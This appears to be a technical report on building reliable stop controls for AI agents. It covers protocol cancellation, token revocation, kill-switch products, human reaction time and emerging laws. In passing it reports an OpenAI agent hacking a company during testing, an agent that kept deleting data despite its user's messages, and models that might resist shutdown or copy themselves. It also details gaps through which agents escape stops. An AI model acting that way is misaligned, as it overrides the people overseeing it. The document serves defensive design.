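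A tool may keep running even after the cancel arrives. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) SDK for Ruby does not forcibly end a tool that never checks its cancel token. According to MCP's *Cancellation*, a disconnection cancels the tool's handler in one mode of the C# SDK. In the other mode, the handler's token lasts as long as the session, so losing one connection may not cancel the handler.

The protocol also makes it harder to find out what happened, because the server should not answer a canceled request and the client should ignore any answer that still arrives. This is fine for a search whose results are no longer needed. But if a refund went through just before the cancel, the client would ignore the confirmation the operator needs. The shop should log late answers to refund calls even if the agent never reads them.

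### Background tasks

An MCP server can respond to a tool call with a task, which is an ID for work that continues in the background. The runtime polls the task and can resume polling after a crash. Since the task does not depend on an open connection, killing the runtime doesn't cancel it. The runtime has to send `tasks/cancel`, but even then the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work", according to the Model Context Protocol extension.

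The server decides for each request whether to create a task, so the label server might answer directly when load is light and return a task when it is busy. The same kill would then cancel the first job but leave the second running. A developer who tested only under light load would expect every job to stop.

A server can return a task only if the runtime declared support for tasks in that request. The shop could omit the declaration from its refund requests so that a disconnection always counts as a cancel, but some servers would then reject the requests because they can handle them only as tasks.

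For refunds, though, a task has an advantage, because the runtime can check how it ended. After a cancel, the status may stay at "working" and then change to "completed" if the work finished first. The extension allows a client to delete its record of the task and stop checking as soon as it has sent the cancel, but the shop shouldn't do that when money is involved. Even the status "cancelled" means only that the request did not complete, so a canceled batch of 40 refunds could still include 12 that went out.

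### Other agents and model providers

A2A's cancel gives the caller more information than MCP's bare acknowledgment because it returns the task's updated state or an error. But one error, `TaskNotCancelableError`, covers tasks that have already completed, failed or been canceled, so the caller has to request the task's state to find out which happened.

A2A also lets agents work together without revealing their internal state or tools, so the shop may learn that the courier's task is canceled without learning whether a van has already left. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for its version of the A2A cancel, says callers should expect no more updates on a canceled task "if supported". A successful cancel could therefore look the same to the shop as a hung courier agent, which is another reason to request the task's state.

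OpenAI's cancel call works only on requests made in background mode, in which the runtime starts a long model request and checks back for the result. For an ordinary request, the runtime can stop listening for the response but has no ID it can cancel this way. The runtime can safely send the cancel call twice, which helps if the first attempt was lost on the network.

A canceled status may not be final in practice. In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, Jha (2025) reported on a Microsoft help site that a background request to GPT-4.1 first showed "cancelled", then a few minutes later showed "completed", with the full response. This is one user's report from July 2025, and the fault may no longer exist, but checking the status a second time takes little effort.

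None of these protocols can force a remote service to stop. Requiring services to carry out every cancel request would not help much, because a payment service cannot cancel a payment it has already sent, and the rule would only encourage false confirmations. It would be more useful to an operator if services had to report which effects had already happened.

### Finding the work to cancel

To cancel the label job, the supervisor needs its ID. MCP once had a call that listed tasks, but the July 2026 revision moved tasks into an extension and removed the call, according to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Model Context Protocol design document justifies the removal on security grounds, because many servers cannot tell which caller owns a task and could show one customer's tasks to another. On such a server, the ID is also a task's only protection, so anyone who finds it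 in a log could cancel the task.

A2A still has a list call that can filter by conversation and status, so the shop could use it to find every unfinished courier task for the recall. For MCP tasks, the shop has to keep its own list.

A small gap remains even then, because an MCP server must store a task before it returns the ID. If the supervisor kills the main agent between those two steps, the label job exists but nobody at the shop has its ID. The runtime can reduce this risk by logging its own reference number before the call and including it in the tool's arguments, if the tool has a field for it. Someone can then ask the server's owner to find the job by that number.

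The list also has to stay complete during the stop. Otherwise the main agent could launch a third helper while the supervisor is canceling the first two, or replace a helper that it thinks has crashed. A simple version looks like this:

```
launch(run, work):
    in one database transaction:
        if run is stopping: refuse
        add work to run's list
    start the work and save its remote ID

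stop_all(run):
    mark run as stopping
    for each item on run's list, at the same time:
        if it is a helper:       stop_all(item)
        if it is a remote task:  send its cancel and check its state
    stop run's local processes
    report each item as ended, finished first, refused or unknown
```

The transaction ensures that a new helper is either on the list before the stop begins or never starts. Writing to `cgroup.kill` solves the same problem for local processes, but the kernel cannot do this across machines. The supervisor also needs a time limit for each item, so that an unresponsive courier agent doesn't delay the stop on the second server.

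A cancel request must also reach the copy of the service that holds the task. In MCP's extension, the client puts the task's ID in a header of each web request, so a load balancer can send the cancel request there. This addresses the fault in version 6 of Helix Agents, where a stop request could reach a server that had no record of the run.

### What a helper inherits from the main agent

The shop may rely on a hook to check prices, or to deny every refund once the operator has pressed Stop. A helper has its own loop, so a hook on the main agent doesn't necessarily run there. Microsoft sets out these rules for Azure SRE Agent, which calls helpers "children":

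| Where the developer installs the hook | Does it check the main agent's tool calls? | Does it check the helper's tool calls? |
|---|---|---|
| On the main agent | Yes | No, but it can block the launch of the helper |
| On the helper | No | Yes |
| For all agents ("user-global"), before or after a tool | Yes | Yes |

A price check installed only on the main agent would therefore block its €480 refund but let a helper issue the same refund. Global hooks for the start and end of a run don't carry over to helpers. If the shop used an end hook to record when agents finish, it would get no record for a helper unless the helper had its own hook.

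Microsoft advises against using a global hook as a final backstop. Hooks on the main agent run first, and the first "ask" or "deny" ends the chain. Suppose a global hook denies all refunds to stop the whole group, but a hook on the main agent asks a person to approve refunds above €100. The global hook never runs for the €480 refund, and a team leader who taps "Allow" could let the refund through after the stop.

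A helper agent, unlike the main agent, cannot pause to ask the user for approval, so if a hook returns "ask" before a helper's tool call starts, the runtime blocks the call. This is probably because a helper works for the main agent and has no conversation of its own with the user. If it paused for an answer, the main agent could also be left waiting on a question that nobody had seen.

Blocking the call is safe if the refund hasn't gone out. But if a hook returns "ask" after the tool has run, the runtime hides the result and prompts the helper to try another approach, which could lead to a second refund.

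### Why a disabled agent can still use its tokens

If a helper ignores a cancel, the shop can take away its access to the payment service. Agents often get this access through tokens. The agent proves its identity to an authorization server, which issues a signed token stating what the holder may do and when the token expires. The agent then sends the token with each refund request.

In a common design, the payment service checks the token's signature and expiry time itself. This is fast and works even when the authorization server is down, but it doesn't check whether an administrator has disabled the agent. A disabled agent can't get a new token, but it can use the old one until it expires.

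For example, at 15:00 the helper on the second server has 20 customers left to refund. It sends one €48 refund a minute, the first of these at 15:00:30. An administrator disables the helper's identity at 15:00, but nobody kills its process. Its token could be one issued at 14:30 that lasts 60 minutes, or one issued at 14:58 that lasts 5 minutes.

| Token | What else the administrator does | Refunds after 15:00 | Total |
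|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Nothing | 20 | €960 |
| 60 minutes | Revokes it at 15:01; the payment service checks only signature and expiry | 20 | €960 |
| 60 minutes | Revokes it at 15:01; the payment service asks the authorization server about every request | 1 | €48 |
| 5 minutes | Nothing | 3 | €144 |

Revoking a token means telling the authorization server to treat it as invalid before it expires. As the second row shows, that doesn't help if the payment service never checks with that server. Short-lived tokens limit the damage at any service that checks the expiry time. But agents have to renew them frequently, and an outage at the authorization server would soon stop every agent in the shop.

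Okta, which makes software for managing logins and access, describes the same limit in its kill switch for AI agents. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server by hand. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but existing ones stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them.

Okta's switch has no automatic triggers yet, though the company plans to add them. Until then, Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for the administrator. If several agents share the authorization server, disabling it could also keep healthy agents from renewing their tokens.

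If helper agents use the main agent's identity, an administrator can disable them all at once, but the payment service's log won't show which one sent a refund. With separate identities, the shop can stop one helper and leave the others running, as long as it has a complete list of them. Separate identities seem better for refunds, especially if the supervisor can disable all of a run's identities with one command.

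### Blocking the network and the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wants organizations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, including, when necessary, by restricting agents' network access and their communication with the systems that run the model. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and using short-lived credentials where possible.

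Blocking the shop's connection to the model provider is a useful way to stop helpers that are missing from the shop's list, because every helper needs the model to choose its next action. The block does not stop a script that a helper has already started, and it fails if the runtime can switch to a second provider. It also stops every healthy agent that uses the same connection.

A network block is more direct because it can keep a running script from reaching the payment service. The NCSC recommends denying connections by default and allowing only those an agent needs. This also makes an emergency stop easier, because the administrator has a short, known list of connections to close.

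The NCSC advises against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, which fits the case for a supervisor outside the runtime. This advice is provisional, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance.

### Preventing a relaunch

A killed agent can return if a scheduler, a job queue or a colleague restarts it. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a commercial product designed to prevent this. CrowdStrike, a security company, says its switch will stop an agent, keep it from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines, and block it from the company network. An authorized administrator triggers the switch, and the product records every action.

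CrowdStrike says its product will stop agents first at the gateway, usually a server that agents' requests pass through, and "soon" on the endpoint, the computer where the agent runs. A gateway stop could block the shop's agent from reaching outside tools while its process kept running and changing local files. The agent could also escape the block if it were relaunched on a computer outside the chosen group.

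According to TechRadar, Straiker sells a switch that can revoke an agent's access to particular tools, and Trust3 AI has one that can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls too low. These are product descriptions, not test results. Blocking an agent's own connections would not cancel tasks it has already given to other companies, so a buyer would want to know whether such a switch cancels those tasks too.

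Disabling an agent's identity prevents a relaunched agent from getting a new token on any machine, though it works slowly against an agent that already has one. It doesn't protect against an agent that starts with a permanent API key, so the shop has to replace those keys too. The NCSC's advice includes API keys, SSH keys and logged-in sessions among the credentials that determine how much damage an agent can do.

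### The order of the steps

These measures can interfere with each other. If the administrator blocks the main agent's network first, its runtime can't send cancel requests to the courier or the label server. A firewall that silently discards traffic can also hide the disconnection from the label server, which may then keep working until its own time limit expires. And if only the runtime's token can cancel the courier's task, the shop can't cancel it after revoking that token.

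The supervisor should therefore send the cancels from a machine outside the block, with its own credentials. It can then cut off the agents immediately and cancel their remote tasks at the same time. At 15:00 it would:

1. mark the main run as stopping and disable restarts, retries and the refund queue;
2. block both servers' agents from the payment service and the model;
3. cancel the label job and the courier's task with its own credentials;
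4. disable the agents' identities and revoke their tokens;
5. kill the agents' remaining processes and check the state of every remote task.

The supervisor can start the second, third and fourth steps together, because none has to wait for another. If it has no courier credentials of its own, it must either send the cancellation through the main agent's runtime before blocking it, or block the runtime immediately. Blocking immediately is better here, because wrong refunds are going out every minute and an unnecessary collection costs much less. Someone at the shop can still phone the courier to cancel the collection.

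## Can a person press stop in time, and what does the law require?

The steps at 15:00 began only after the operator had noticed the wrong refunds and decided to act. An agent keeps working in the meantime, and this delay can cause more damage than a slow stop.

### Where the seconds go

Suppose the shop tells an agent to delete old test records from its customer database. The agent misreads a date and starts deleting real customers' records, two per second. If the wrong deletions continue for 45 seconds, the shop loses 2 × 45 = 90 records. The times below are invented and assume an operator is at the desk.

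| Part of the delay | Seconds | Records lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The fault shows in the event log | 2 | 4 |
| The monitor recognizes it | 5 | 10 |
| The alert reaches the operator | 8 | 16 |
| The operator understands the alert | 15 | 30 |
| The operator decides to stop the run | 6 | 12 |
| The operator finds and presses Stop | 4 | 8 |
| The stop takes hold | 5 | 10 |

Each second saved anywhere in this chain saves two records, so the shop should start with the delay that is easiest to shorten. That is probably the 15 seconds the operator takes to understand the alert. If the alert reads "anomaly in run 7c2", the operator has to check a log to find out what happened. Listing the last ten deleted customers with their recent orders, above a Stop button, might cut the 15 seconds to 5 and save 20 records. Making the stop itself instant would take far more engineering and save at most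 10 records.

In other runs, the problem comes after the operator tries to stop the agent. In the €480 case, 65 of the 120 seconds came after the operator pressed Stop, and the payment service would have emptied its queue even if the operator had been quicker. Yue noticed her agent's deletions while they were happening, but her messages didn't stop it. A team has to time each step in its own chain to know what to fix.

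The 45-second figure also assumes that the alert reaches someone quickly. Suppose that in one incident out of twenty the operator is away and the alert takes ten minutes to reach anyone. That incident lasts 637 seconds and loses 1,274 records, which raises the average loss per incident from 90 records to about 149. In this example, calling a second person after 30 seconds without an answer lowers the average to 93 and saves more records than the better alert does.

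The shop can also slow the agent down. At one deletion every five seconds, the agent deletes only nine records during the same 45-second delay. A legitimate clean-up of 3,600 records would then take five hours instead of 30 minutes, which hardly matters if it runs overnight. But no reaction is quick enough to stop a tool that can delete the whole database in one call, so the shop has to check each call to that tool before it runs.

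### How closely people watch their agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, is based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and its other services. The median turn in Claude Code lasted 45 seconds, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki, a site of notes on AI research. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. A person who needed 45 seconds to stop the agent would therefore be too late for about half of all turns.

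The longest turns pose the opposite problem, because they last longer than most people will watch a screen. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported, and that share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, users also interrupt more often, with the rate rising from 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

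That reading is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how well either group supervises. Some interruptions only add a detail the user forgot to mention, and nobody counted the errors that users let through without interrupting. The two groups may also bring different tasks. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic cautions that Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so part of the shift may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves.

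A second figure is often cited as evidence of approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "OK" without reading. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. That rate could come from fatigue, or from careful users whose agents mostly request sensible things. Suppose the shop's team leader receives 200 refund requests, four of them wrong, and approves 186, which is also 93%. The 14 rejections may include all four wrong requests or none of them, so the approval rate doesn't show whether the leader is checking carefully. To find out, the shop would have to plant some bad requests and count how many the leader catches.

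Projects may accept some agent-written code without anyone reviewing it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had written and projects accepted between May 7 and June 5, 2026. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The projects belonged to organizations or had at least ten stars on GitHub, so they weren't all private experiments. A developer could still have read the code before submitting it without leaving a formal review, and the sample is too small to rank the agents reliably.

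These figures suggest that many users are not attentive enough for a design that relies on someone reading every request or watching every minute. None of the figures measures how fast a person can stop an agent that has gone wrong.

### Approve, interrupt or renew

The shop could have the operator approve each deletion beforehand, or watch the run and interrupt it. It could also make the run halt automatically unless the operator regularly renews its permission. This last arrangement resembles the leases that programs use for locks, except that a person renews the permission.

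Take the clean-up of 3,600 records at two per second, and assume that an approval takes 5 seconds and a renewal takes 10.

| Arrangement | Operator's time for a healthy run | Records lost to a fault | How good work gets stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every deletion | 5 hours | None, if the operator reads every request | The run waits whenever nobody answers |
| Watch and interrupt | 30 minutes | About 90 | The operator misreads a healthy run |
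| Renew every 5 minutes | 50 seconds | Up to 600 | The operator misses a renewal |

Approving every deletion is the option least likely to work as planned, even though it looks the safest. Few people would still be reading the requests after an hour. The shop could instead have the operator approve one list of 3,600 records and use a gate to block any deletion not on it. The operator then makes one decision, with time to check a sample. This works for a clean-up, where the agent can state its plan in advance, but not for a support desk, where each customer's message changes what the agent should do next.

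Watching lets the agent work at full speed. In practice a monitor would do most of the watching, so the operator's workload depends on the number of false alarms.

Renewal covers the case in which the operator has fallen asleep or lost the connection, but a fault can still do damage between renewals. If renewals are five minutes apart and a fault starts just after one, 600 records are lost by the time the operator catches it at the next. Renewing every minute cuts the loss to 120 records but makes it more likely that a missed renewal will halt a healthy run. If the operator misses 5% of renewals, the chance of at least one such halt is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, with five renewals per run and 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%, with 29.

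A limit on the number of actions may work better than a time limit. If the run halts after every 100 deletions, a fault can destroy at most 100 records before the operator has to look, however fast the agent works. The supervisor or the gate must count the actions, because a faulty loop might never check its own limit. Operators can still get into the habit of pressing "Continue" without looking, as they can with "OK".

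A mix of approvals, monitoring and renewal makes sense for most businesses. An irreversible action, such as dropping a database table, should require approval, and these will be rare enough that someone might read each request. Ordinary refunds can run under a monitor. Renewal suits long runs that nobody is watching, especially at night.

### When should the stop be automatic?

If the monitor could halt the run itself, the shop would skip the four parts of the delay that involve the operator. That would remove 33 of the 45 seconds and save 66 of the 90 records. An automatic stop would also work at night and would not be subject to alarm fatigue.

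However, a monitor checks only what someone programmed it to check. A burst of 40 refunds in ten minutes looks like a fault, but on the day of a product recall the shop wants those refunds issued, and an operator who has heard about the recall will let the agent continue.

The choice depends on how often the alarm is right and what a wrong stop costs. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, s the amount an automatic stop saves when the alarm is real, and c the cost of halting a healthy run. Assume that the operator would have recognized every false alarm. The automatic stop is then worth having if

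p × s > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (s + c)

Suppose restoring a deleted record costs €2, and stopping 33 seconds sooner avoids having to restore 66 records, which saves €132. If restarting a healthy run costs €10 of someone's time, the automatic stop pays off once 7% of alarms are real. Even a mediocre monitor, with one real alarm in six, meets that threshold. But if the run is moving the whole database to a new server, and halting it halfway costs €1,000, at least 88% of alarms would have to be real.

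Automatic checks can replace approvals as well as stops. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which software decides whether an action needs the user's attention. Willison considers it better than constant approval requests, because "confirmation fatigue is real", but points out that it would still not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads, since they can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

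The best arrangement is often an automatic pause followed by a human decision. The monitor blocks new deletions immediately, and the operator then takes as long as necessary to decide whether to resume or end the run. A false alarm delays the run by a few minutes instead of ending it. This works only if the run can safely wait, so a developer has to decide in advance where it may pause.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

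Lawmakers have begun to write stop controls into law, but most of the rules are still proposals.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply | Is it enough to stop the model's text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | In force as law, with later start dates for these duties | Providers of high-risk systems | Probably not, if tools can still act |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | No vote; in committee when last listed | The largest model companies | For one of four required capabilities |
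| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | An attempt at fast passage failed | Companies that sell advanced models | Unclear |
| California's shutdown recommendations | Not law; lawmakers have drafted bills | Large developers of advanced models | Depends on the final bills |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems are mainly those for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and those in regulated products such as medical devices. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

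The wording refers to the system, not just the model inside it. If a hiring agent has queued 200 rejection e-mails and its Stop button only stops the model from generating text, the e-mails will still go out. It would be hard to argue that this system had come to a halt, let alone in a safe state, though no court has tested this interpretation.

The Act doesn't define "safe state" or set a time limit. The phrase arguably supports letting a delicate step finish before the agent stops, since interrupting a database update could leave the data in a worse condition. A provider could therefore defend a five-second grace period more easily than a button that does nothing until a hung tool returns.

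Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. A warning in a manual might technically address this, but it would do little to help a team leader who is handling the two-hundredth approval of the day.

The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on July 27 and moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The shop's refund agent probably falls into neither group, so Article 14 would not require the shop to give it a stop button.

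### Two bills in the US Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is more specific about what a company must be able to stop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that they did so after an OpenAI agent in testing hacked a technology company. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still showed the bill in committee in late August. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

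Lieu's draft of July 13 covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. The company must also offer the system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require such a company to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output;
- end users' access to the system;
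- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

A button that stops only the model's text would meet the first item but probably not the last, because the draft defines an AI system to include software and tools that operate autonomously by using AI. If the company hosts the whole agent, "shut down" could reasonably include the runtime and its tools, but the draft doesn't define the phrase or mention actions already under way. If a shop runs its own agent on the company's model, the company can cut off the model but may still have no way to stop the shop's refund tool.

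The department could order a stop after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The definition excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The OpenAI agent's attack began in a test, so a company in the same position might claim this exception. However, the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and this agent attacked an outside company.

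An order would come too late to be the first line of defense, because the department would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If that took one hour, the agent in the example could delete 7,200 records. The power makes more sense for cases where a company can't or won't act.

The draft has strong requirements for confirming that an order was carried out. The company would have to confirm this itself, and the department would have to verify it through an audit, system data or an inspection. Violating the rules on such orders could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model and its operating data, which would help investigators find out what the agent had done.

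A mistaken order could also leave every customer of the model without service for days. A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the department took up to five days to decide. The draft therefore tells the department to consider milder steps first, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version. The department must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure.

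Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler rule in September, the AI Emergency Button Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills. On September 16, Kennedy tried to speed up the bill with a request that needed every senator's consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate could still take up the bill in the usual way.

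Kennedy described the bill as requiring a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States, with the companies deciding when to use it. A company can see its own systems and could act within minutes, but it loses revenue whenever it uses the switch. Kennedy's description leaves unclear whether the switch must end tool calls or only the model's output. Paul objected to the rule's breadth, wondering whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

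Paul's example shows a real drawback of stopping the software, since a hospital may need it to keep working. But that is a stronger reason to define a safe way to stop, such as falling back to a pharmacist's manual check, than to have no stop at all.

### California's executive order and what followed

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18 gave state officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, including a possible emergency shutoff for advanced models, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order didn't require anyone to install a switch. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

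The resulting report goes further than the order. It recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) notes that the report describes several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off switch.

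The state's power would be a backup for when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

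The most useful technical idea is to require companies to look for ways their own shutdown could fail. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a supportive commentary by Wiblin, lists a model that resists, a model that copies itself elsewhere, and outsiders who gain access to the shutdown controls. An independent evaluator would check the tested plan. This is better than requiring only a stop button, because Crewroom had a working button and its command still kept running.

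However, these are all failures to stop the model. A company could pass such tests while a customer's tools kept sending refunds that the model had requested before it stopped. The bills would have to cover work already in progress if lawmakers want "shutdown" to include stopping the model's effects.

The checks also depend on who does them. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The report suggests the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire their own.

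As of December 2, none of this was binding. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned another order the following week to prepare agencies for laws the legislature hadn't yet passed. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law". The new legislature meets briefly on December 7, then breaks until January 4, the day Becerra takes office. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) reports that Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, therefore expects the subject to wait until January.

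Wiblin explains that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency law would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Becerra could also call a special session, where a simple majority is enough to pass a law. CalMatters reports that such a law could take effect immediately, while Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ends. The state constitution supports Wiblin's account, unless lawmakers also reach the two-thirds needed for urgency.

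## What must the runtime expose, and how is each part tested?

Most of the failures described so far happened because the runtime either offered no control that could reach the work, or offered one but reported success too early. The eight requirements below address these failures, and a team can build and test them or demand them from a vendor.

| Requirement | Failure it answers | Interface | Test |
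|---|---|---|---|
| A registry of live runs, with owner and location | A stop request reached a server that had no record of the run | `list_runs` | Start runs on two servers and compare the list with each server's processes |
| A control channel that works while the loop is stuck | The hung refund's loop never read the stop flag | A supervisor outside the loop answers every command | Freeze the runtime process, then stop the run |
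| Separate pause, cancel and kill | A tool ignored a cancel, and the operator had nothing stronger | `pause`, `cancel`, `kill` | Stop one tool that honors a cancel and one that ignores it |
| A stated limit on stop latency | A stop waited for the end of a step that never ended | A deadline in every receipt | Time at least 30 stops |
| Propagation to helpers and remote tasks | A helper on a second server kept issuing refunds | A parent and a list of started work for each run | Kill the main agent without warning and count what survives |
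| A stop record that blocks retries and restarts | A job queue gave a killed run's job to another worker | `allow_restart` | Restart every server and queue after a stop |
| Authenticated, repeatable commands | Anyone who could write to the agent could fake a halt message | A caller identity and a request ID | Send each command twice, then once with the agent's own credentials |
| A final report of what ended, what landed and what is unknown | Crewroom reported a command as aborted while it was still running | `report` | Compare the report with the payment service's records |

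### The commands

The supervisor, the small separate program that can kill a run's control group, provides the interface below. It also stores the registry, so a stuck agent loop cannot delay its responses.

```
list_runs()                        -> id, task, owner, server, parent, state, last progress
pause(run, request_id, reason)     -> receipt
resume(run, request_id)            -> receipt
cancel(run, request_id, reason)    -> receipt
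kill(run, request_id, reason)      -> receipt
status(run)                        -> state, items still open
report(run)                        -> ended, landed, prevented, unknown
allow_restart(task, request_id, reason)

accept_stop(run, request_id, caller, reason):      # used by cancel and kill
    if caller may not stop run:         refuse
    if request_id is already stored:    return its receipt
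    in one database transaction:
        store a receipt with the time and the deadline
        write a stop record for run.task
        if run is running or paused:    set its state to "stopping"
    return the receipt
```

A receipt confirms only that the supervisor has stored the command. No command returns "stopped", because nobody can know the outcome when the command arrives. The caller has to look it up with `status` and `report`.

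The request ID makes it safe to press Stop again when the network loses the first reply. The supervisor matches the repeated ID and returns the original receipt. The ID is even more useful for `resume`, where a delayed duplicate could otherwise restart a run that the operator has since paused again.

The stop record should identify the task, because a job queue that retries the refund starts a new run with a new ID. If the record identified only run 7c2, the queue could start run 7c9 on the same complaint a second later.

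Stopping should require less authority than restarting, because a mistaken stop usually wastes only a few minutes, while a mistaken restart can repeat a refund. In the shop, anyone on call could stop a run, but only its owner could clear the stop record. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that legal demands for a stop button rarely specify who may press it, when, or who is accountable if nobody does. The registry's owner field at least records whom to call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that reviewers also have the power to revoke an agent's tool access or switch to manual work. Without that power, they can approve actions but have no real way to intervene.

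The agent must not be able to call `allow_restart`. A test that Joshi suggests for a runtime's settings also works here. The tester sends the same command with a person's credentials and with the agent's, and checks that only the person's command succeeds.

### Finding the work and keeping it stopped

The registry has to list more than processes. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a shutdown controller that uses records of everything an agent has started or delegated, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. Agents must not be able to change these records. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work as well. Lu proposes this design for testing AI systems safely and reports no measurements of it.

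Some work starts only because the agent has stopped. Lu's example is a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal, or heartbeat, from the agent. In the shop, a backup agent might take over the refund list when the main agent's heartbeat stops. The supervisor has to disable that trigger before killing the main agent. If the service must stay available, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

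Saved state can also cause a stopped run to resume. Joshi describes a deliberate stop that leaves in place the crash marker that makes the runtime continue interrupted work. The next restart then continues the work the person had ended. A good test therefore includes a reboot, followed by a wait long enough for every scheduled job to come due once.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that when a main agent shuts down, it signal its helpers to do the same. A hung or killed main agent can't send that signal, so the supervisor should send it instead. The publication also suggests limiting how many helpers can run at once and giving every agent a maximum lifespan, which would eventually end a helper that is missing from the registry.

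The control channel can run on separate hardware. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), NVIDIA's Sentry design monitors agents from outside the host machine's trust domain, and the company claims it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. The vendor's claim covers only this trigger, and a quarantine wouldn't recall a refund that the payment service has already received.

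### What a latency limit can promise

Khan's four clauses set no deadline for a stop. Adding one requires a separate limit for each kind of work. The shop could promise that its gate will block new effects within one second and that local processes will end within eight. It cannot set a limit for a payment service that another company runs, but it can promise to list any unsettled payment as unknown within 30 seconds.

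A few quick stops don't prove that the limit holds. If none of 30 test stops exceeds it, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 does, that figure falls to about 1%.

### Four states

```
running           -- the supervisor accepts a stop -->   stopping
stopping          -- the last open item closes -->       stopped
stopping          -- the deadline passes first -->       stop unconfirmed
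stop unconfirmed  -- the last open item closes -->       stopped
```

An open item is a process, a remote task or an effect. A process closes when it ends. A remote task closes when its server confirms that the task has finished or stopped. An effect closes when it has happened or can no longer happen. A paused run also moves to "stopping" when the supervisor accepts a stop. No arrow leads back to "running", because a restart creates a new run after someone clears the stop record.

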